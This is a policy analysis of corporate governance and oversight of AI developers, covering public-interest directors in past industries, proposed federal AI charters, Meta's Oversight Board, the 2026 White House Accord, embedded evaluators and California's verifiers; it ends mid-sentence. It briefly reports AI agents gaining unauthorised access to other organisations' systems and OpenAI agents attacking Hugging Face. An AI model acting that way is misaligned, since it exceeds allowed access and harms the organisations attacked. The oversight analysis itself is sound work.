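Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, reaches a harsher conclusion. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, published her study on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. She describes the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares the companies' practices with their stated missions, and looks for ways to hold them to those missions.

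Lévesque finds that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", which she attributes to their need for capital. Even after enormous growth, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) adds that stock-market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first, although they also give activists new tools, such as shareholder campaigns and disclosures required by securities law.

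Whether three companies are enough depends on the claim. Lévesque also makes a modest one, that corporate structure alone does not force a company to keep its promises. One clear case is enough to support that, and OpenAI provided one in November 2023, when its legal structure, about as strong as its founders could devise, failed in less than a week.

The claim that financial interests win every time is much harder to support. One exception would refute it, and there are several candidates. The SSC delayed models, and OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned release. A defender could answer that these decisions were good for business in the long run, because another incident like the Hugging Face attack would have cost far more. That may be true, but nearly any cautious decision can be explained this way, and if every such decision is treated as self-interest, no evidence could count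 against the claim. Lévesque would need to say in advance what a company that put its mission first would have done differently.

A third possible reading is that special structures make no difference, but this is hard to establish from only three companies. Google DeepMind, the only one with an ordinary structure, also has a parent company that can pay for research out of profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise huge sums from investors. The companies with the most protection for their missions have therefore also been under the most pressure to abandon them. If all three behave alike, the protection may be useless, or it may be offsetting the extra pressure.

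Comparing OpenAI before and after each change of structure avoids some of this difficulty, because the company is the same. But the value of its models, the number of its competitors and its need for money all grew over the same period. OpenAI also changed its structure partly to raise money, which supports Lévesque's view that financial pressure gradually weakens governance structures. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this process "amoral drift", and Tallarita said in 2023 that nobody had yet designed a company that could prevent it. But structure and conduct influence each other, so one cannot treat structure as the cause and conduct as the effect.

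The public cases are probably unrepresentative as well. A board's defeat by management gets wide coverage, as in 2023, but if a committee quietly gets a model delayed, the public may not find out unless somebody sues. Even without this bias, a handful of cases could easily mislead. A trust that changed the outcome of one conflict in five, on average, would still fail to change any of five conflicts about a third of the time.

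Lévesque is therefore right that nobody should rely on these structures alone, and her account of financial pressure explains much of what OpenAI has done since 2019. The evidence does not support the stronger conclusion that the structures are worthless. A better comparison would examine how companies with different structures handled similar events. This is possible for the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If researchers could establish who at each company learned of the problem, how soon, and who had the authority to stop the work, they could say more about what a foundation or a trust adds to an ordinary board.

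## What have public-interest directors achieved in other industries?

Public-interest directors have achieved very little on most boards. The United States first put government appointees on the board of a large private company in 1816, and other countries have since tried regulators' nominees, outsiders at audit firms and directors elected by employees. These directors have seldom changed a decision that the rest of the board wanted. In the clearest case where they affected events, they did so by passing information to a president who was already looking for a reason to act.

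### Government directors at a railroad and a bank

The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 created the Union Pacific, which built the eastern part of the first transcontinental railroad with federal loans and land. Stockholders elected most of the board, and the U.S. President appointed two directors, who could not own the railroad's stock. An 1864 amendment gave the government five of the twenty seats. On paper, these five directors were well equipped to oversee the company. At least one of them had to sit on every committee, and they had to inspect the line, answer the Secretary of the Interior's questions and report anything his department ought to know.

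None of this prevented the Crédit Mobilier scandal. The railroad's leading stockholders also owned Crédit Mobilier, a construction company, so they were in effect signing contracts with themselves. The railroad overpaid for the work, the insiders kept the difference, and the railroad was left with debts, including its federal loans. One 1867 contract, worth about $48 million, covered 667 miles of track. A House committee under Jeremiah Wilson put the builders' total profit at about $44 million with their stocks and bonds counted at face value, or $23 million in cash terms. The economic historian Robert Fogel later estimated the profit at $13 million to $16.5 million in *The Union Pacific Railroad* (1960).

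Oakes Ames, a congressman and one of the railroad's promoters, had sold Crédit Mobilier shares cheaply to other members of Congress. James Brooks, a congressman who was also one of the government directors, held his shares in his son-in-law's name. A second House committee, under Luke Poland, concluded that Brooks had obtained fifty shares for far less than they were worth, and that the company had meant to influence him both as a legislator and as a government director. The House censured Ames and Brooks in 1873.

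Other government directors seem to have been honest. In 1868 one of them, an engineer named Jesse Williams, sent the Interior Department an estimate that put the line's cost well below what the railroad was paying. The government did little in response to his warning, which came more than three years before a newspaper exposed the affair.

From 1816, the President appointed five of the twenty-five directors of the Second Bank of the United States, a private bank that held the federal government's money, with the Senate's consent. Nicholas Biddle, who ran the bank, kept them off the committee that handled much of its important business. In 1833 four of them examined the bank's spending for President Andrew Jackson and reported that Biddle had spent heavily on political printing with little accounting. Jackson, who already wanted to destroy the bank, cited their report when he moved the government's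 deposits elsewhere. The Senate sided with the bank and refused to confirm the four for another term.

These directors mattered because Jackson controlled the deposits. They also took part in his political campaign against the bank, so they are a poor model of impartial oversight.

### Comsat's three presidential directors

Congress used the idea again in 1962 for the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which was to run the American part of a global satellite network. Some senators wanted to give the satellites to AT&T, the dominant telephone company, and others wanted public ownership. Lee Loevinger, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had the idea of letting the President appoint some of the directors. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), he said the provision for these appointments probably did as much as anything to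 break the deadlock.

Comsat's founding statute, published in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, made it a company "for profit" and not a government agency. The President appointed three of the fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent, for three-year terms. Communications companies and the other stockholders elected six each. A 1969 amendment, also published by JAXA, changed how stockholders elected their directors but kept the three presidential seats.

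In *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, Levin (1965) saw Comsat as an experiment in building responsibility for the use of power into the company itself. He asked whether it could become a prototype for other industries or would turn into the "subterfuge and sham" that its harshest critics predicted.

President Johnson's first appointees to Comsat's board were Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors; George Meany, the country's most powerful union leader; and Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California. All three already had demanding jobs, and the statute gave them no staff or duties of their own. When Kerr left, a U.S. Senate committee considered William Hagerty, the head of another university, to finish his term. The directors depended on the company for information. Jerry Breslow, the Comsat officer who served the board, said in a COMSAT History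 Project interview that his office edited the papers for each meeting and answered directors' requests.

Comsat launched its first commercial satellite in 1965 and lasted until Lockheed Martin bought it in 2000. It is hard to find a decision that the presidential directors changed. Loevinger had hoped they would "leaven" the owners' interests, but by 1985 he thought no institutional arrangement could protect a particular interest for generations. He also pointed out that presidents make thousands of appointments and personally choose almost none of the appointees. Still, he was not sure that purely government or purely private ownership would have worked better.

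### Fannie Mae before 2008

Levin also noted a concern that small investors might take the presidential appointments to Comsat's board as a government endorsement of the stock. This concern applies more strongly to Fannie Mae, a shareholder-owned company that Congress had chartered to buy home loans from lenders. Investors lent to it at low interest rates because they assumed the government would rescue it.

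By the 1990s, Fannie Mae's charter had the President appoint five of its eighteen directors each year. They had to include at least one person each from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, and at least one with a record of working for consumers, communities or low-income housing. At least three of the five seats therefore went to industries that gained when Fannie Mae grew. The seats were also useful for patronage. Freddie Mac, its smaller rival, had the same arrangement, and in 2000 President Clinton appointed his former aide Rahm Emanuel to its board. The Chicago Tribune later reported that Emanuel earned at least $320,000 for about fourteen months on the board.

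In 2006 an investigation by Fannie Mae's regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, found that the company's managers had manipulated its accounts between 1998 and 2004, partly to earn bonuses, and had misstated profits by an estimated $10.6 billion. The board included directors appointed by the President for nearly all of that period. The regulator blamed the board for being poorly informed and for failing to act independently of the chief executive, Franklin Raines.

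President Bush stopped filling the presidentially appointed seats on Fannie Mae's board in 2004. Congress abolished the seats in July 2008, weeks before the government took control of the company. Fannie Mae made its riskiest purchases between 2005 and 2007, so presidential directors had no part in them, and nobody can know whether they would have objected.

### India's stock exchanges and Britain's audit firms

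On each of these American boards, the other directors could easily outvote the government appointees. India has gone much further. Stock exchanges are businesses that police the brokers who pay them, so since 2012 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, has required exchanges to have at least as many "public interest directors" as shareholder directors. SEBI appoints these directors for three-year terms, usually from names the exchange proposes. They are supposed to report serious problems to SEBI.

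The National Stock Exchange (NSE), India's largest, went through two scandals under boards that included public-interest directors. In the first, some brokers with computers next to the exchange's own could receive price data slightly before others. An anonymous letter alerted SEBI to this in 2015. In 2019, SEBI ordered the exchange to give up about 6.2 billion rupees, then roughly $90 million, plus interest. A tribunal overturned most of that order in 2023 but agreed that the exchange had lacked due diligence.

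The second scandal is better evidence of how the directors performed. Chitra Ramkrishna, NSE's chief executive from 2013 to 2016, emailed confidential business plans to an outsider she described as a spiritual guide living in the Himalayas. She also hired an adviser at more than ten times his previous pay. According to SEBI's order of February 2022, the board, including its public interest directors, learned about the emails in 2016, kept its discussion out of the minutes, did not tell SEBI, and let her resign with thanks for her work.

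British audit firms have a milder version of public-interest directors. Auditors check companies' accounts for the benefit of investors, but the companies pay them, and four firms audit nearly all the largest companies. Since 2010 a governance code has called for the biggest audit firms to appoint independent non-executives, outsiders who look after the public interest in how the firm is run. A 2016 revision set a minimum of three. They can take professional advice at the firm's expense, and they talk to the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. But the firm's partners choose them and set their pay.

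KPMG had these non-executives during its last years as auditor of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. The regulator fined KPMG £21 million in 2023 for its work on Carillion's audits. This is only weak evidence against the non-executives, who oversee the whole firm and do not review individual audits. But the regulator evidently wanted something stronger, because in 2020 it told the four largest firms to separate their audit work from the rest of their business and put it under an audit board with an independent majority.

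### What employee directors changed in Germany

Histories like these cannot show what a company would have done without its public directors. Economists have better evidence on a related arrangement, in which employees elect some of the board. Even there, simply comparing wages at companies with and without employee directors is misleading, because companies that have them tend to be larger and more unionised, and such companies pay more anyway.

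Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining got around this problem in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) by studying a change in German law. German stock corporations have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Until August 1994, employees elected a third of its members even in small corporations, with some exceptions for family firms. The reform dropped this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep it. A small corporation founded in July 1994 therefore still needs employee directors, while a similar one founded that September does not.

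The economists compared corporations founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after it. Because age might explain a difference between the two groups, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. If the older firms paid 3% more than the younger ones in both comparisons, for example, the employee directors would have added nothing to pay.

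The estimated effect on wages was close to zero. Employees whose representatives held a third of the board seats did not receive a larger share of the company's income, and their pay did not follow its profits more closely. Companies with employee directors did not invest less, and may have invested more, although a standard economic theory predicts that investors will hold back for fear that employees will capture the returns. An earlier version of the paper estimated that these companies' fixed assets rose by tens of percent, which is surprisingly large and should be treated with caution. It also found that they outsourced less work.

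Two later studies in other countries point the same way as the evidence from the German reform. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad, Nilsson and colleagues, 2020) found that Norwegian companies with employee directors pay more, but that the gap nearly vanishes after accounting for company size and union membership. In 1991, Finland gave employees in companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) found that this right had no effect on how often people quit and at most small benefits for job quality and pay. Interviews for the study suggested that the Finnish representatives helped information flow but did not gain much power.

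Employees are in some ways easier to represent on a board than the public. They know the company from inside, can vote their representative out, and agree on wanting better pay, whereas the public has no such agreement and no easy way to hold a director to account. If giving employees a third of the seats does not raise their wages, two or three seats for the public might achieve less.

However, German employees already had unions and works councils to bargain for them, so a board seat may have added little. People who might suffer from a dangerous AI model have no such channel, so their first representative could add more. Pay rises also cost shareholders money every year, whereas a safety test may cost them little and protect them as well. Employee directors seem to have had more influence on investment, where both sides could gain, and public directors might likewise be most effective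 when caution costs shareholders little. They would then be least effective when caution is very expensive, which is the case that matters most.

### Why some directors mattered and most did not

| Board | Seats | Who chose the directors | Term | Whom they could inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bank of the United States | 5 of 25 | The President, with the Senate | One year | The President |
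| Union Pacific, from 1864 | 5 of 20 | The President | One year | The Secretary of the Interior |
| Comsat | 3 of 15 | The President, with the Senate | Three years | Nobody in particular |
| Fannie Mae | 5 of 18 | The President | One year | Nobody in particular |
| Indian stock exchanges | At least as many as shareholders have | The regulator | Three years, renewable | The regulator |
| British audit firms | At least three, since 2016 | The firm | Set by the firm | The regulator |
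| Small German stock corporations | One third | Employees | Up to about five years | Employees |

Seven boards are too few to separate the effects of the number of directors, their access to information, staff, length of term and reporting. But they do show that more seats are not enough, because NSE's public interest directors had parity in seats and still helped to keep a secret. A formal right to information is not enough either, since the Union Pacific's government directors had a place on every committee.

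Having somebody to report to who wants the information and can use it seems to matter most. Jackson met both conditions, and the Interior Department apparently did not. The directors at NSE chose not to call on the regulator, which had the power to act. Perhaps they feared for the exchange's reputation or found it hard to denounce colleagues. A rule requiring such directors to report certain events within a fixed number of days, with a personal penalty for silence, would have made their choice easier.

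Short terms weaken directors who might make trouble. The Senate could punish the Second Bank's directors within a year of their report, and a president could empty Fannie Mae's five seats by making no new appointments. A single long term would protect directors better, but it would also make bad directors harder to replace.

None of the American statutes gave its government directors a staff. A part-time director who gets all her papers from the company, as Comsat's did, will mostly learn what managers choose to tell her. The law professor Christopher Stone recognised this problem and, in *Where the Law Ends* (1975), proposed public directors with their own staff. In 1976 Ralph Nader, Mark Green and Joel Seligman called for federal charters for the largest corporations. *Reflections on Public Interest Directors*, a 1977 law review article, called the public-interest director "an idea that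 can no longer be ignored", but Congress did not act on it.

### Jayapal's National AI Charter framework

The idea of a federal charter returned for AI on 1 October 2026, when Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would come up for reapproval every ten years.

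Each company's board would have one seat each for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and compliant.

Jayapal's plan was not yet a bill when Broadband Breakfast reported on it in late November, and *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) still called it a framework on 4 December. The plan does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter. Neither Broadband Breakfast's account nor Jayapal's own article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), explains who would choose the three directors or who could remove them. The older cases suggest that a bill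 would need to settle both points before anyone could predict what the directors would do.

Two other 2026 proposals would give the public far more than three seats. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax that would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. A seven-member commission, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* adds that the government would get equal representation on the companies' boards.

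*First, Do No Harm* (2026), a plan from Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, calls for the public to appoint or elect a bare majority of every frontier developer's board. These directors could never afterwards work for a major technology company. The plan cites Norway's role in the energy company Equinor and the public directors of the Federal Reserve as precedents. Neither fits well, and in Equinor's case Norway already has a shareholder's power because it owns two-thirds of the company.

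At each regional Federal Reserve bank, the Board of Governors in Washington appoints only three of the nine directors. Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York bank's board in 2008, was one of these appointees and also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs. Goldman came under the Federal Reserve's supervision that September, and Friedman bought more of its stock before he resigned from the New York bank in 2009.

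By contrast, the accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 lets companies choose their own people. According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), it calls for internal controls, internal checks on safeguards and outside auditors, but its only requirement for the board is that an independent committee receive reports on problems and their fixes.

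### Would three reserved seats help?

The main argument for Jayapal's proposed board seats is that directors hear about plans while they are still easy to change. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, argues that AI harms can spread too fast for enforcement after the fact, and that fines do not undo the damage. The safety specialist would also fill a gap, since neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee in October 2026 was an AI specialist. Even a director who is always outvoted can ask for the test results, have an objection written into the minutes, and make it harder for colleagues to claim later that nobody warned them.

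Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the framework. Common Dreams quotes her comparing AI developers with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, all of which must meet public terms before they do business. The comparison is a good argument for licences and testing but a weaker one for board seats, because governments mostly control those industries through inspectors and approvals and let the owners choose the directors.

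The oldest objection to public-interest directors is that the companies they oversee can capture them. Brooks took shares from the people he was supposed to watch. A safety specialist whose next job will probably be at another AI company has a subtler reason to go along with management. El-Sayed's ban on later employment would address that, but it would also put off many of the people who understand the technology. It might work better for a public-interest advocate than for a mid-career engineer.

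Divided loyalty is harder to fix. A union representative on the board would owe the same duties as the other directors, and would normally have to keep the company's secrets. If she learned of a plan to replace half the staff with AI agents, she could not simply tell the union. Federal law could change those duties, but a bill would have to say how. Otherwise, she could side with union members only where their interests matched the company's. A union seat is also poorly suited to improving safety, because workers who own stock or fear for their jobs may not want a dangerous project slowed.

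Who appoints the directors also matters. If the President does, the public seats will reflect whoever won the last election. Common Dreams notes that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have opposed legislative restrictions on AI, and a president with those views could fill the seats with friends of the industry or leave them empty, as Bush did at Fannie Mae. If the company appoints them, it will choose people it is comfortable with. Appointment by an independent regulator looks better than either, but India does this, and NSE's directors let their regulator down. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's cap of one or a few government seats would at least limit the damage from a bad appointment.

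Reserved seats could also upset some developers' existing arrangements. Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors. If Congress added three more, the trust would elect four of ten and lose its majority. To keep its majority, the trust would need seven seats on a board of thirteen, which is large for a body that might have to meet at short notice. Congress could avoid this by letting the trust's own directors fill the reserved seats if they have the right backgrounds, but that would remove most of the independence the seats are meant to provide.

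Under Jayapal's framework, federal officials would test high-risk systems before release and could order a shutdown. Three directors in a minority would add little to those powers over a finished model. They could add more in the months before a model is ready to test, when managers decide how much computing power safety work gets or whether to resume an experiment after a server crashes. OpenAI's managers made the second kind of decision in July 2026, days before their agents attacked Hugging Face. A director who specialized in safety might have heard about the crash in time if she had a staff of two or three, a long fixed term and a duty to report such events to the charter authority. Otherwise, she would probably have learned of it from the papers for the next board meeting.

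## Where does self-regulation end and external oversight begin?

External oversight begins where a company can no longer choose, pay and dismiss the people who oversee it. Most of the oversight that American developers and officials set up in 2026 does not meet that test. The auditors in the White House Accord, the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in, and a standards body that three developers are planning all depend on the companies they would check. California's new verifiers are partly external, because the state can withdraw their official status, but no developer has to hire one.

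### Five tests of separation

Self-regulation is oversight whose rules, members or funding the company itself can change. Five questions show how far an overseer is from that:

1. Who appoints the overseers?
2. Who pays them?
3. Who can remove them?
4. What may they see without asking permission?
5. Can they compel the company to act, or publish what they find?

Whether oversight is external depends on who appoints, pays and can remove the overseers. To achieve anything, the overseers also need access to the company and the power to compel it to act or to publish what they find. A regulator that knows only what companies put in their press releases can do little, even if it is fully external.

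The table applies the tests to seven kinds of overseer, as they usually work.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove | What it sees without asking | Can it compel or publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Managers | The company | Managers | Most of the work it is part of | Neither; it advises |
| Board committee | The full board | The company | The full board | Board papers | Can compel if the board has given it the power; rarely publishes |
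| Mission trust | The company at first, then the trustees | Usually the company | Usually the other trustees | Little beyond agreed reports | Only indirectly, by replacing directors |
| Hired auditor | The company | The company | The company | What the contract covers | Cannot compel; publishes if the contract allows |
| Embedded third-party evaluator | The company, by agreement | The company, donors or both | The company, by ending access | Internal systems that the agreement covers | Cannot compel; publishes if the agreement allows |
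| Licensed verifier | The company, from a list the state approves | The company | The company; the state can also withdraw the licence | What the contract or the law covers | Can refuse a certificate |
| Government regulator | The government | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | The government | What the law lets it inspect | Both, within legal limits |

The overseers who see the most of a developer's work tend to be the easiest for it to remove. A safety researcher may see a test go wrong as it happens, but her managers can dismiss her within the week. The company can't dismiss a regulator, but the regulator may not hear about the test until months later, if at all.

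Who pays an auditor can matter a great deal, even without a bribe. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings.

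Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was about 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from pay alone. It is still much better evidence than anything available for AI auditors.

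### Can self-governance withstand the profit motive?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI. They wanted governments to regulate, but warned that badly designed rules could burden smaller companies. Toner restated the argument in November 2026.

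Toner and McCauley claimed only that self-governance is unreliable, and the 2023 crisis at OpenAI is enough to support that. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has since obtained delays, but these don't refute the claim because managers did not resist them.

Roberto Tallarita shares their doubts but still sees a role for unusual corporate structures. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) summarises his view that a company needs some power in its basic structure to counterbalance the chief executive, who can otherwise remove any internal safety team. On this view, a strong board is necessary for safety but may not be enough.

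Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, thinks companies should also protect people below the board. His example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that reviews a model's risks before leadership decides. When he wrote, the chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal. The board relied on this group to tell it about dangers, so directors got the information they needed to check the chief executive from people he had chosen.

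Caputo bases the remedy on independent government agencies. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on its securities. An AI company could similarly let its board ratify appointments to the safety group, bar managers from dismissing the group's members without cause, and set aside funding for it that doesn't depend on the company's growth. The group would report directly to the board.

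This would make it harder for managers to hide a problem. Caputo admits that it would also slow decisions down, and he thinks some external regulation would still be necessary. The protections would last only as long as the board wanted them, so even a well-protected unit remains a form of self-regulation.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the danger of self-regulation. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but under Caputo's design, someone other than the researchers' managers would have had to agree that it did, and colleagues would have had less reason to fear that the researchers were really fired for raising concerns.

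Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, wants to move oversight outside the company without giving all of it to the state. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that the government authorise private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. If a certifier was careless, the government could withdraw its authorisation, and the developers it had certified would lose that protection.

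Private certifiers could probably hire experts and update their standards faster than an agency, but developers might shop for the most lenient one. The threat of losing authorisation deters certifiers from being lenient only if officials can recognise leniency, which takes the same scarce expertise that makes private certifiers attractive.

The protection from lawsuits also weakens a board's own reason to prevent misuse, so the certifier has to prevent misuse at least as well as the fear of lawsuits did.

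### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has already tried handing some of its decisions to an outside body that it pays for. Its Oversight Board reviews decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who helped it select the other early members. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Board and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes.

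Meta can't take its money back or punish members for their votes, which gives them more separation from the company than a hired auditor has. But Meta appoints the trustees and can decline to add money when the trust runs low.

Meta must obey its Oversight Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. On broader policy, the Board can only make recommendations, to which Meta must reply in public. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations.

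Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos are both members of the Board, and the 75% is the Board's own count. It also includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part, so it doesn't show how much Meta changed. Public disputes between Meta and the Board give a different kind of evidence:

- In 2021 the Board upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump but told the company to replace the indefinite penalty with a defined one. Meta did so, setting it at two years. It had refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions about the case.
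- Meta told the Board that cross-check, a system that gave prominent users extra review, applied to a small number of decisions. Leaked documents then showed that it had covered about 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board said that Meta had not been fully forthcoming.
- In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video and left the accounts alone.
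- In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure.

Across these disputes, which are prominent cases rather than a fair sample, Meta obeyed the Board's binding orders, rejected important advice when it wanted to, and controlled what the Board could find out.

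Yoshino and Lemos draw on their experience to set out three conditions for AI oversight. First, the overseers must be independent and come from many parts of the world. They need to control their own membership, make some decisions that bind the company, and have funding the company can't take back. Second, they must apply standards the company can't change for its own convenience. These could be international human rights law or commitments the company has made in advance. Third, the overseers must publish their decisions and reasoning, and the company must respond publicly.

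Yoshino and Lemos also want overseers to serve fixed, staggered terms and to be removable only for cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) falls short on this and, in their view, operates in "near-total opacity". They have an interest in the model they recommend, but they describe their own Board as a work in progress.

Their second condition is harder to meet than they suggest, because a company's own promise counts as an outside standard only if someone else must consent before it changes. They offer Meta's community standards as an example of rules to which a company has committed itself, but Meta loosened those rules in 2025. Anthropic also committed in advance to pause training, and later rewrote that pledge.

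The Board's model also fits AI less well than the three conditions imply. Removing one post costs Meta almost nothing, so the company can easily accept a binding order. Delaying a model could cost a developer billions of dollars, which makes a release more like the policy questions on which Meta kept the final word. Speed is another problem. The Board has averaged about three decisions a month and may take up to 90 days over an ordinary case. A board for AI would need to decide on a finished model within weeks, or have access to it long before it was finished.

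### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed an AI safety accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's terms on internal controls, audits and a board committee. The controls must cover models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work and report to the committee, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

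None of these commitments obliges a company to publish the auditor's findings or to delay a release because of them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Judged by the five tests, the auditor and the committee are no different from an ordinary hired auditor and an ordinary board committee.

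The committee's independence depends on who elects the directors. At Meta and SpaceX, each company's founder could vote out any member who displeased him.

The accord gives the committee a source of information other than managers, which most of these boards lacked before. A director who had received a critical report from an auditor would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the accord told the administration's AI task force on 3 December that they would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of 2026. They said they would have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the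 company has settled the minimum standards for the controls being audited.

The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Until then, a company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. That risk is real for companies that want federal contracts and friendly policy, but it depends on what the president cares about at the time.

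### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems, whereas an auditor usually comes in for a defined job. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Having an evaluator present could solve much of the information problem. The evaluator can question a decision before managers carry it out and provide the outside verification that Christiano wants.

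An evaluator that relies on a company's cooperation can still publish unwelcome facts. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used OpenAI's records to examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning. In August 2026 it reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

The inquiry also shows the extent of that reliance. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and ran its analysis on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. The sum is trivial for OpenAI but could be a large expense for a nonprofit, and a model might share the blind spots of its close relatives. Nothing suggests that either fact changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could have refused to provide the credits or the records, and METR would have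 had no right to object.

OpenAI had begun to act on its promise by 19 November, when Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, referred to the company's "new somewhat embedded evaluators". How far the arrangement counts as external depends on its terms, because without protections the company can ask the evaluators to leave. It would be close to external oversight if an outside fund paid the evaluators for several years in advance, the company could not end their access without a stated cause, and they could publish without its approval, with narrow exceptions for security.

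### An industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body to set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

Such a body could make it harder for any one developer to loosen its own rules, because its rivals would have to agree. It could also ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause. But the developers could agree to loosen the rules together, and the public would have no vote.

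Industry bodies have worked better when a government regulator has backed them. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute inspects and rates plants, and its members take the ratings seriously partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant. Securities brokers fund their own regulator, FINRA, but a federal agency must approve most changes to its rules. The three AI developers' plan has no equivalent of either federal agency.

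### California's licensed verifiers

California has come closest to putting Ball's idea into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 what an AI auditor must do to be designated an "independent verification organization". The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, a companion law that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

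The bill lost much of its force on the way. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions:

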